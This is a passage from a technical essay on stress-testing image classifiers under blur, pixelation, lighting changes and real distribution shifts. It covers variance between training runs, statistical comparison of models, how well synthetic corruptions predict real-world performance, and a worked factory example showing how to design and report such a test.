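| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracies vary over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. If the accuracies on pixelated images follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen networks differ by more than 2.3 points half the time, and the best and worst of 50 differ by about 11 points. BiT is far more accurate in every row, but it varies more than ResNet-50 under reduced contrast. The 30 BiT networks share their pretraining, so repeating pretraining for each one might have made them vary more.

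The choice of images cannot explain the spread in accuracy under pixelation. If the networks were equally good and made independent errors on each image, their accuracies on 50,000 images would have a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The measured standard deviation is 2.4 points.

On clean images, most of the measured difference between training runs is chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, and their measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 points. Subtracting the variance that independent errors on each image would produce implied a standard deviation of only 0.034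 points in true accuracy. On three collections of real images unlike ImageNet's, the same calculation gave standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.26 points.

D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between clean accuracy and accuracy under each corruption, and between one corruption and another. With 50 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be distinguishable from zero, so they could not rule out a modest relationship. Noise in clean accuracy also lowers the correlation that can be measured. If measured clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.118 points but true clean accuracy has one of only 0.034, even a perfect link between true clean accuracy and robustness would appear as a correlation of just 0.29. Whether the link is weak or hidden by noise, for a developer who has only the measured accuracies, the run with the best clean score is hardly more likely than any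 other to be robust.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Similarly, a system of equations with more unknowns than equations has many solutions and no basis for choosing among them. A network may classify clean images equally well using fine texture, outlines or some mixture. The random seed helps determine which it uses, and the difference may show only when pixelation destroys the texture.

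Underspecification differs from a flaw that improves accuracy on data like the training set. Some photographs of skin lesions, for instance, contain ink marks that surgeons drew around suspicious moles. A network that uses the marks scores better on held-out photographs of the same kind, so every training run is likely to learn to use them. Retraining with several seeds helps distinguish the two problems. If all runs fail alike, the cause is probably something they share, whereas a wide spread suggests underspecification. The pixelation results show both. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 points, far more than the difference between any two runs, so underspecification explains why some networks did worse than others but not why all of them did badly.

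D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random initial values in the last stage of training. They then tested the copies on photographs from five types of camera, one of which was absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set. The unfamiliar camera's set had 287 images and the standard set had 3,712, and smaller sets vary more by chance, but the difference remained significant after they allowed for that (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so a hospital with that camera could not have used the standard test to choose between them.

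Their results for a skin-condition classifier are less certain. Across ten retrained copies, accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy did. To estimate how much small groups would vary by chance, the team shuffled the skin types among the images at random. Only one of the four groups they checked stood out, with a p-value of 0.03. Under Holm's method, the smallest of four p-values would have to be 0.0125 or less to count as significant, and the team treats the result as exploratory.

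A developer who can train a network several times should choose among the runs by their accuracy on augmented sets that match the conditions of use. Picking the most accurate of five ResNet-50s on pixelated images would gain about 2.8 points on such images over the average run, while picking by clean accuracy would gain almost nothing. Accuracies under different corruptions are only weakly correlated, so the best network under pixelation may be ordinary under low contrast. The developer should then measure the chosen network on images that weren't used to choose it.

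Another option is to keep all the networks and average their predictions, which usually raises accuracy on both clean and altered images. Under pixelation, however, averaging all 50 ResNet-50s was less accurate than using the best single one.

### False claims that one model beats another

Published comparisons often ignore both sources of chance. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers on classification and segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour) from a leading 2023 medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The typical classification paper reported a gain of one percentage point on 500 test images.

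For each paper with enough data, the team estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first, or better. In classification, this probability depends on how many images only one of the two methods gets right. The papers rarely report that number, so the team estimated it from five networks tested on 12 other medical tasks. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers. A test set would need about 4,000 images, at least eight times the usual size, to support a claimed one-point gain in accuracy.

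These percentages are the shares of papers in which the risk of a false claim exceeds 5%, so they do not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The classification figure comes from only 43 papers. The estimate may also be too pessimistic for accurate classifiers. When the assumed share of images that both methods get right was impossibly low for a paper, the team raised it to the lowest possible value, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. For accuracies of 90% and 89% on 500 images, that assumption gives a risk of about 31%. If the methods shared most of their errors, with both right on 87% of images, the risk would be about 16%. That is still well above 5%, so the main conclusion holds for a typical paper.

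The calculation treats each method as one fixed model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds the variation between seeds, with a standard deviation of one point for each method. In its simulations, a method then needed a lead of more than about 3 points to make a false claim unlikely. A larger test set cannot remove this requirement, because the seeds alone give the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Even with unlimited images, a one-point lead would have a 24% risk of being false.

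One point is probably too high an estimate of chance variation in clean accuracy on a large test set. Sanchez and colleagues took it from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where the small number of cases causes some of the variation between seeds, and they expect less variation on larger sets. One point is more realistic for stress tests. On 50,000 images, the ResNet-50s' accuracy varied by 0.7 points under motion blur, 0.8 under low contrast and 2.4 under pixelation.

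### How many training runs does a stress test need?

One training run is enough for a company checking whether the classifier it is about to install can withstand blur, because it will use only that network. But one run per method is weak evidence for a researcher's claim that a new training method makes networks more resistant to blur. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a single stress-test result describes one trained model, not an architecture or a learning algorithm. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations based on five tasks. In these, comparing single runs produced a winner in about 10% of cases where no real difference existed, and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter.

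The number of runs depends on the spread between them and on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, gives a formula for the smallest detectable difference, which rearranges to

k ≈ 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / D²

Here k is the number of runs per method, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs, and D is the true difference in mean accuracy. As before, the factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The next table uses the ResNet-50 figures and assumes that s₁ and s₂ are equal.

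| Corruption at level 5 | Standard deviation | Runs to detect 1 point | Runs to detect 2 points | Runs to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast | 0.8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Pixelation | 2.4 | 91 | 23 | 4 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the researcher knows the standard deviation. With five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Five runs per method is a reasonable minimum, and ten or more are necessary when the runs vary widely or the expected gain is small. The researcher can do five runs, measure the spread under each corruption, and use the formula to see whether more are needed. The spread on clean images can't replace these measurements, as the pixelation results show.

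More images cannot make up for too few training runs. Suppose the accuracy of each of two methods has a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, and on 20% of images one method's network is right and the other's is wrong. With one run each and 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 3.7 points. Using 50,000 images reduces it only to 3.4, while ten runs per method on the original 1,000 images reduce it to 1.8 or less.

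Giving both methods the same seeds doesn't help much, although testing them on the same images helps a lot. Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed, but multiplied a single starting value by 1.001 in one network of each pair. After full training, the two disagreed on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as networks with different seeds (5.19%). Two training methods differ by far more than one value, so a shared seed gives their runs little in common.

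Huang tried to narrow the confidence interval without adding runs by using records from early in training to explain some of the variation in final accuracy. With 50 runs per method, this narrowed the interval by up to 9%, but with ten it widened the interval in all nine comparisons, by up to 12%.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as much as possible between runs, including the split between training and test data, because the seed is only one of many arbitrary choices. They also suggest requiring a new method to beat the old one in at least 75% of paired runs, a more practical standard than statistical significance alone. Under pixelation, a method would need an average lead of about 2.3 points to meet that standard.

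## Does passing the test predict performance on real images?

Passing the test predicts performance mainly on real images that differ from the originals in much the same way as the altered images do. Across about 200 networks, robustness to image corruptions was only weakly related to robustness on a newly collected ImageNet test set. Artificial changes match their real counterparts more closely in some cases, such as blur, than in others, such as fog. A network can also pass because its developers trained it on the changes used in the test, so a pass is less informative than a failure.

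### New photographs from the same source

Even clean accuracy does not carry over fully to new photographs. Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Like the originals, the new photographs came from Flickr, and people had uploaded them at around the same time. Online workers checked the labels under the original instructions, and the team kept 10,000 images. The team did not mean to change the weather, camera or style, yet accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 points lower on the new set.

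| Network | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet-5 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The order of the networks hardly changed. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both sets and AlexNet 64th on both. A straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

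Clean accuracy thus predicted which network would do better on new photographs, but it overstated how well every one of them would do.

Chance cannot explain a drop this large, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most one point. The team's best explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder. At least ten workers had looked at each candidate image, and the team knew what share picked it as an example of its class. In the main test set the average share was 0.73, close to the 0.71 of the original images. When the team sampled from images that at least 70% of workers had picked, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on average. With the ten most-picked images of each class, it rose by 2.1 points. The labels were correct in all three sets.

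A later analysis found statistical biases in how the team had built the new set. Correcting for them cuts the drop to 3.6 points, according to Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The difficulty of a new set of real photographs depends on how people selected them, so a tester has to allow for that selection when comparing the set with an augmented one.

### Effective robustness

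Because clean accuracy predicts accuracy on new photographs so well, a network can do better on them simply by being a better classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, separates this general improvement from robustness. For a network f with accuracy acc₁ on the standard test set and acc₂ on a shifted one, *effective robustness* is

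ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here β converts the network's clean accuracy into its expected accuracy on the shifted set. Taori and colleagues estimated β by converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)) and fitting a line to 78 networks trained in the ordinary way. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

ResNet-152, for example, has a clean accuracy of 78.3%, so the simpler straight line above predicts 66.7% on the new test set. It scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. The fit that Taori and colleagues used gives almost the same figure, 0.27.

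High effective robustness alone does not make a training method useful. A method could lower clean accuracy by 20 points and accuracy on shifted images by 10, which would place the network above the line but leave it less accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute *relative robustness*, the change in acc₂ compared with the same network trained without the method. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

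They tested 204 networks and asked whether effective robustness to corruptions went with effective robustness on real images. On the new ImageNet test set, the correlation was 0.24 among the networks that had special training or extra data. Squaring 0.24 gives about 0.06, so robustness to corruptions accounts for only about 6% of the variation. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. The result for corruptions was different on other real images:

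| Real images | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| New ImageNet test set | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions, settings and views) | −0.01 |
| Single frames from ImageNet-Vid videos | 0.61 |
| Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |

The correlations may be higher for video because video frames often contain blur and compression damage, which the corruption tests also include. The near-zero correlation for ObjectNet is not surprising, because no corruption in ImageNet-C turns a chair upside down or puts it in a bathroom.

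The correlation of 0.24 probably understates the link somewhat, because effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set varies so little. The highest value among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50 was 2.1 points. Four ResNet-50s with no robustness training ranged from −0.8 to 0.3 points, so differences between training runs and recipes account for a good part of the variation, and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero.

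The practical conclusion holds despite this objection. A ResNet-50 trained with two strong augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On the new test set, its effective robustness was only 0.7 points higher, so most of the gain of about 17 points did not carry over to new photographs.

Taori and colleagues caution that they averaged over many corruptions, so particular synthetic changes may still predict particular real ones even if the correlation for the average is low. They found that some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others, though none was consistent across all the real test sets. Networks trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur still had little effective robustness on the new photographs, so the correlation probably reflects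 something else that the more robust networks had in common. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several sets of real images, and its benefits were small and inconsistent.

### Paintings, blurry photographs and French shop fronts

Hendrycks and colleagues replied by collecting more kinds of real images. One of their test sets, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Another has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. They compared ordinary networks with networks that were larger, had extra pretraining, used self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image) or were trained with several kinds of augmentation.

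Everything that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the blurry photographs. On renditions, augmentation worked much better than extra data:

| ResNet-50 | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on about ten times as many images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise in training | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment in training | 8.0% | 53.2% |

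The last row is strong evidence that training on artificial changes can improve results on real images. Error on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain of almost 11 points. AugMix chains and mixes simple image operations, and DeepAugment passes pictures through a second network while altering that network's internal values. Both methods distort texture, and renditions differ from photographs in texture, which is a plausible reason for the gain.

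The evidence from blurry photographs is narrower, because the test set has only 1,000 images and covers only one of the conditions that ImageNet-C imitates. Larger and pretrained networks are also usually more accurate on all images, so their success on blur does not in itself show robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but the blurry photographs and a set of renditions are too little evidence for that claim.

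Augmentation clearly failed in one of their own tests, where they trained networks to recognise types of business from Street View pictures of shop fronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The ordinary network's error was 27.2% on new pictures from those countries, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera system and 56.7% on pictures from France. The best augmentation method lowered the French figure only to 55.4%. In a test with clothing photographs, changes of size, viewpoint and occlusion also reduced performance, and no method helped much more than it did on ordinary images.

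The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Taori and colleagues also tested AugMix combined with DeepAugment on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Both sets of results fit the view that robustness to artificial changes helps when a real change damages the same image features, but does little when the objects themselves look different, as French shop fronts do.

### Neighbouring frames of a video

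The real changes between nearby video frames are much smaller. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before it and ten after it, or about 0.3 seconds on either side. Four people reviewed the frames, pairing each nearby frame with the chosen one, and threw out about a fifth of the pairs because the scene had changed visibly or the label was wrong. The team counted a video as an error if a network misclassified any of the remaining frames near the chosen one.

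On this measure, the median drop among 45 networks was 16 points on one collection and 10 on the other. These are worst-case figures over about 20 frames, so they are not comparable to average drops on ImageNet-C. Still, the frames looked alike to people, and nobody had picked them to make a network fail.

Shankar and colleagues suspected that compression damage in some frames was to blame, so they also tested networks trained on one kind of corruption each, such as Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression. This training did not make the drop smaller. The figures for the YouTube collection show why the choice of measure matters:

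| ResNet-50 | Chosen frame | Worst nearby frame | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| Training with a corruption | 62.3% | 45.7% | 16.6 |

Training with a corruption improved accuracy on single frames by 5.3 points, which agrees with the higher correlations for video frames in the table above. It improved accuracy on the worst frames by only 1.9 points. The training therefore raised average accuracy but did little to make the classifier's answers steady from frame to frame.

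### Matching one artificial change to one real condition

An average over 15 corruptions is a crude predictor of performance in snow. Comparing performance on artificial snow and real snow is more useful, and Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made several such comparisons in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They studied networks that label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on the Cityscapes collection of street scenes. They scored the networks on Cityscapes images with the ImageNet-C corruptions applied at level 3, and on real photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.

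| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |

These are correlations between raw scores, so they are not comparable with the 0.24 of Taori and colleagues. A network that is better in general will score higher on both artificial and real snow, which can produce a high correlation by itself. The low correlations are therefore more surprising. Artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog even though differences in general quality raise the correlation, and artificial frost was a better one. Artificial snow predicted scores in real snow, although the two look different to a person. So a tester cannot judge from appearance whether an artificial change will stand in for a real one.

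The result for night has a simpler explanation, which is that the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C only makes images brighter, while night photographs are darker. Images darkened by varying amounts, with added noise, would be a fairer match, but Agnihotri and colleagues did not test them.

Dünkel and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and images from their generative model, which shows objects in conditions such as snow. The network's accuracy improved on a set of real shifted images, without a significant drop on ImageNet. This suggests that the generated changes resemble real ones in some way, but it doesn't show that a score on the generated images would predict a score on real images.

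Newer networks have not removed the gap between the two kinds of test. Jeon and colleagues found that foundation models, large networks pretrained on very broad data, did well on datasets with controlled changes but were often less effective on real-world datasets. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers trained from scratch, by fine-tuning a pretrained network, or by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The methods ranked differently on real shifted images than on ImageNet-C, where the fine-tuned network scored 75.5%, the one trained from scratch 72.2%, and three distilled ones between 70.7% and 71.2%. The first two figures each come from a single training run, so this is limited evidence.

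### Passing because of training

If a network has trained on the tested change, its score measures how well it learned that change. Taori and colleagues trained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet images with one or a few corruptions at random severities. With some exceptions, the networks became robust only to the corruptions they had trained on. Earlier studies also found that networks fine-tuned on one kind of noise or blur gained little on other kinds.

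The robustness a network learns can be very specific. The noise-trained Inception-v3 discussed earlier lost most of its accuracy on noisy images when they were lightly JPEG-compressed after the noise was added. It would have scored well on a test that used uncompressed noisy images, but almost all phone photographs are compressed.

Training on one change can make a network worse at handling another. ImageNet-X is a set of human labels that record how each ImageNet validation image differs from typical images of its class, for example in pose, background or lighting. Researchers used these labels to study colour jitter, the random colour changes that many developers use in training. Colour jitter helped networks handle differences in colour and brightness but made them worse at handling differences in pose, which a test that varied only brightness would not have shown.

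ImageNet-C's rule against training on its 15 main corruptions is meant to stop networks from passing just because they have already seen those corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues followed the rule and note that the operations in AugMix and DeepAugment do not overlap with the corruptions in the test. But corruptions with different names can have nearly the same effect. A network trained on speckle noise, one of the four corruptions that ImageNet-C sets aside for development, is also well prepared for the three kinds of noise in the main test.

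Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measure this kind of overlap. For two corruptions, a and b, they train one network on a, one on b and one on clean images only. They divide each network's accuracy under a corruption by its clean accuracy, which gives a ratio R. The overlap is

½ × [ (gain in R under b from training on a) / (gain in R under b from training on b) + (gain in R under a from training on b) / (gain in R under a from training on a) ]

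with negative values set to zero. Suppose training on shot noise raises R under shot noise from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on Gaussian noise raises it to 0.7. The first fraction is then 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the second fraction is the same, the overlap is 0.75, and a test on shot noise is hardly a new challenge for a network that trained on Gaussian noise.

Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap for every pair among 40 corruptions and sorted them into six families. Five roughly correspond to changes of position, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. They then measured the accuracy drops of 21 other networks under all 40 corruptions. The drops had an average correlation of 0.67 for two corruptions from the same family and 0.10 for two from different families. A held-out perturbation is therefore a real test of generality only if the developers trained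 on nothing from its family.

The families also affect how well a suite predicts results on real images. Laugros and colleagues generated thousands of suites and compared the networks' average drops in accuracy on each suite with their drops on five sets of real or drawn images, including the new ImageNet test set and ObjectNet.

| Suite | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from 2 families | 0.67 |
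| 6 corruptions from 3 families | 0.69 |
| 6 corruptions from 6 families | 0.72 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 families | 0.75 |

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P averaged between 0.65 and 0.70. However, they predicted drops on the new ImageNet test set better than the new suites did, and Laugros and colleagues do not know why.

These correlations are much higher than 0.24 mainly because they use raw drops in accuracy. Laugros and colleagues write that the networks had comparable clean accuracy, but a ResNet-18 scores about 70% and a much larger network about 84%. More accurate networks tend to lose less on both artificial and real changes, which raises the correlation. With only 21 networks, a correlation of 0.70 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.38 to 0.87. The advantage of drawing on more families appears in all five image sets, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

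### Wear from repeated use

A suite can also become less useful without anyone training on it. If developers try many versions of a network and keep the one with the best score, they gradually fit their choices to the test.

For clean accuracy, this effect seems to be smaller than many researchers feared. When Recht and colleagues built their new test set, researchers had been choosing networks by their accuracy on the old one for almost ten years. If those choices had exploited quirks of the old images, later networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old images came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones. The study cannot rule out overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy on the new images by the same number of points, because that would not change the relative gains.

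That reassurance may not extend to corruption suites. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million images but only 15 kinds of corruption, and a training recipe can easily suit some of the 15 by chance. Suppose 50 recipes are equally good against corruptions in general, but their average scores on these 15 differ with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 50 will then appear about 2.2 points better than it is. More images would not reduce this excess, because it comes from the choice of corruptions.

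Recht and colleagues suggest that overfitting stayed low partly because the networks people train are fairly similar. Augmentation recipes give developers more freedom to aim at a particular test, even unintentionally. Developers can check for this by running the chosen network on corruptions that played no part in the choice, such as the ten dissimilar corruptions in the companion to ImageNet-C. If most of its lead over other networks disappears there, the lead came from being tuned to the original suite.

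### Testing a network on its weakest training images

A recent proposal uses the test openly to guide training. Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025), in *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, build a validation set from the training images on which a network is least stable. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make 50 copies of each training image with random noise. A copy scores 0 if the network classifies it correctly, and otherwise scores the network's confidence in the wrong class. The image's score is the average over its copies.
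2. Keep the images with the highest scores, taking the same number from each class. For CIFAR-10, this gives 10,000 images.
3. Apply 15 corruptions and six adversarial attacks to these images, and find the most harmful corruption in each of the four groups (weather, digital, blur and noise).
4. Retrain the network with those corruptions added to AugMix, along with adversarial examples.

The weak images make problems easier to see. Under frost, one network's error was below 30% on the corrupted CIFAR-10 test images but above 40% on its weakest training images. Using them could help a team that has too few labelled images to set many aside.

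However, this choice of images can hide weaknesses, because the network has already learned the training images and may classify them correctly under mild changes that would cause errors on new ones. On brightened copies of its weakest training images, the same network made fewer than half as many errors as on unaltered test images. A developer could mistake this for resistance to brightness changes when much of it comes from memorizing the images. The selected images also depend on the network, so two networks' scores on their own weakest images are not comparable.

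The retrained networks did well on the standard corrupted test sets. The next table gives their mean error in per cent, and includes a version of the method without the corruptions chosen in step 3. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | AugMix | Without the chosen corruptions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 27.5 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 9.0 |
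| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 52.5 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 32.6 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 57.0 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 39.4 |
| Swin V2-B, ImageNet-100 | 30.1 | 27.5 | 28.7 | 23.7 |

When trained without the chosen corruptions, the method was slightly worse than AugMix in every row. Its whole advantage on corrupted images therefore comes from training on those corruptions, which also appear in the test sets. Under ImageNet-C's rules, this makes the comparison between the full method and AugMix unfair.

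Some of the improvement carried over to corruptions that were not used in training. For one network on CIFAR-10, adding four corruptions to the training data lowered the error on all 15, and training on Gaussian noise helped with the other two kinds of noise. On CIFAR-100, however, the same network got worse under motion blur and defocus blur, possibly because training on glass blur made it focus on localised distortions. Nuhu and colleagues do not report the average error on only the corruptions left out of training, which would show how much of the gain is general. They also did not test the networks on newly collected photographs.

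Their idea is still a reasonable way to find and repair faults. The repaired network needs a separate test on new images, with changes from families that were not used to choose the training data. Otherwise the developer learns only that the network has improved on the faults already found.

### What follows from a failure, and from a pass

Suppose a road-sign classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% when software darkens the images by an amount that still lets people read the signs easily. If the drop is too large to be chance and the pipeline is sound, the classifier has a defect, because it mislabels signs that a person can still label correctly. This conclusion doesn't depend on any correlation between accuracy on artificial and real images, because the failures are recorded in the saved predictions.

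How much the defect matters depends on how often signs are that dark where the classifier will be used, and on whether real darkness affects it in the same way. Given the weak correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found, a network that fails in artificial fog may rank quite differently in real fog. Testing the classifier on a few hundred real photographs of the condition can settle whether the defect needs fixing before release.

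If a network's accuracy stays at 94% at every tested brightness delta from −0.3 to 0.3, the tester can expect similar results on new images from the same source with a similar change in brightness. This includes amounts between the tested ones if the steps were small. The result does not support the same expectation for larger changes, for properties the tester left alone, or for a second copy of the network trained with a different seed. A ranking of networks at one strength also may not hold at another. Dünkel and colleagues saw the order change across seven levels of contrast.

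A classifier that passes more tests has been checked under more conditions, especially if the tests use different families of changes, but it hasn't been checked against changes that no one thought to include. AugMix training raises a ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 50.8%, but in the shop-front experiment, a network with the same kind of training still misclassified more than half of the French pictures.

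## How should a stress test be designed and reported?

A stress test should start from a decision, such as whether to install a classifier, because the decision determines which changes to test, how large they should be and what counts as a pass. The tester writes down the pass criteria before running the test, then reports the accuracy and margin of error at every setting, the class with the lowest accuracy, and the conditions the test left out. Another team can repeat the test only if the report also gives formulas, units, software versions and the order of operations. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to state which circumstances affect accuracy, but it does not prescribe a particular test.

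### From a decision to pass criteria

In this invented case, a factory makes equal numbers of four types of small metal part: flat plates, black-coated hinges, and left-hand and right-hand brackets, which are mirror images. Workers sort the parts by hand, but the factory is considering using a camera and a classifier instead. The classifier is 98.6% accurate on 2,000 validation images, 500 of each type, taken under good light. On the factory floor, the lamps fade and vibration slowly turns the camera in its mount.

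The factory must decide whether to install the classifier as it is, install it with a light monitor that stops the line when the lamps are too dim, or keep sorting by hand. It lists the monitor as an option before the test so that nobody narrows the range of acceptable lighting only after seeing a failure.

To set the range of lighting to test, engineers photograph a grey card under the lamps every hour for 30 days. They divide each reading by the card's value when the validation images were taken to get a light factor. Of the 720 light factors, 99% lie between 0.72 and 1.17, so the test range is 0.7 to 1.2, which includes a small margin. The camera mount cannot turn more than 6° either way, which limits the rotations to test.

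Fading lamps scale pixel values down instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so five sets multiply every pixel value by a light factor of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.2. Four sets rotate the images by 3° or 6° in each direction. Six more combine a 6° rotation in each direction with factors of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2, because a turned camera and dim lamps can coincide. With more perturbations, a pairwise design would limit the number of combinations. One further set, at a factor of 0.5, only shows how the classifier eventually fails and does not count towards the verdict. Including the unaltered images, that makes 17 sets and 34,000 predictions.

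Two inspectors then sort 100 of the images at a factor of 0.5 and get 98 right, so the labels remain valid even at the darkest setting. Mirroring is excluded because it would turn a left-hand bracket into a right-hand one.

The packers can correct up to 5% of parts by hand, and an assembly station runs short if it loses more than 10% of any one type. The classifier therefore passes if, at each setting, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is at least 95% for all parts together and at least 90% for every type. This requires at least 1,918 correct answers on 2,000 images overall, and at least 462 on 500 images of a type.

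These criteria are strict on borderline classifiers. A classifier with a true accuracy of 97% would almost always meet the overall criterion at a given setting, but one with a true accuracy of 96% would fail it about 39% of the time. Testing on more images would reduce that risk. The test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a classifier has to pass at every setting in the range, so adding settings cannot make it easier for a bad classifier to pass.

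The test has no minimum for prediction consistency because each part passes the camera only once. A factory that photographs every part twice might need one.

The documentation for the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), a free Python package for such tests, also advises setting thresholds first. According to NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, the right threshold depends on the task, since a two-point drop in detection accuracy may not matter for counting vehicles but may matter a great deal for identifying threats.

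The engineers test the version of the network that will run on the factory's small computer, which stores numbers with 8 bits to save time and energy. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting networks at three levels of numerical precision and on four image collections. It measured how much image corruptions raised each network's counting error, as a percentage of its error on clean images. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers typically changed that percentage by 0.04 points, while going to 8 bits typically changed it by 1.91 points, raising it in 44 of the 104 comparisons and lowering it in 60. A stress test of the 32-bit network is therefore only an approximate guide to its 8-bit version.

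### The finished report

The one-line claim that the factory started with was "The classifier is 98.6% accurate." This table replaces it:

| Light factor | Rotation | Accuracy (95% interval) | Same prediction as on unaltered image | Worst type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 98.6% (98.1–99.1) | 100% | Left-hand, 97.8% | Pass |
| 1.2 | 0° | 97.9% (97.3–98.5) | 98.5% | Plate, 96.2% | Pass |
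| 1.1 | 0° | 98.5% (98.0–99.0) | 99.4% | Left-hand, 97.8% | Pass |
| 0.9 | 0° | 98.3% (97.7–98.9) | 99.1% | Hinge, 97.6% | Pass |
| 0.8 | 0° | 97.4% (96.7–98.1) | 97.9% | Hinge, 94.6% | Pass |
| 0.7 | 0° | 96.0% (95.1–96.9) | 96.3% | Hinge, 88.6% | Fail (hinges) |
| 0.5 | 0° | 84.1% (82.5–85.7) | 83.8% | Hinge, 53.8% | Not counted |
| 1 | −6° | 97.5% (96.8–98.2) | 98.0% | Left-hand, 95.6% | Pass |
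| 1 | −3° | 98.3% (97.7–98.9) | 99.0% | Left-hand, 97.4% | Pass |
| 1 | 3° | 98.2% (97.6–98.8) | 98.9% | Right-hand, 97.2% | Pass |
| 1 | 6° | 97.3% (96.6–98.0) | 97.8% | Right-hand, 95.4% | Pass |
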